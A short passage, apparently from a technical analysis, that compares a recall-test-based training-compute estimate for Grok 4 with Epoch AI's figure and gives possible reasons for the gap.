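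Grok 4 is the only closed model in the table, and its estimate is the worst. Using Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters would raise the estimate only to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still a twentieth of Epoch AI's speculative figure. Unless Epoch AI's figure is far too high, most of the gap must come from a larger share of parameters being active, more training tokens or reinforcement learning, none of which a recall test measures.
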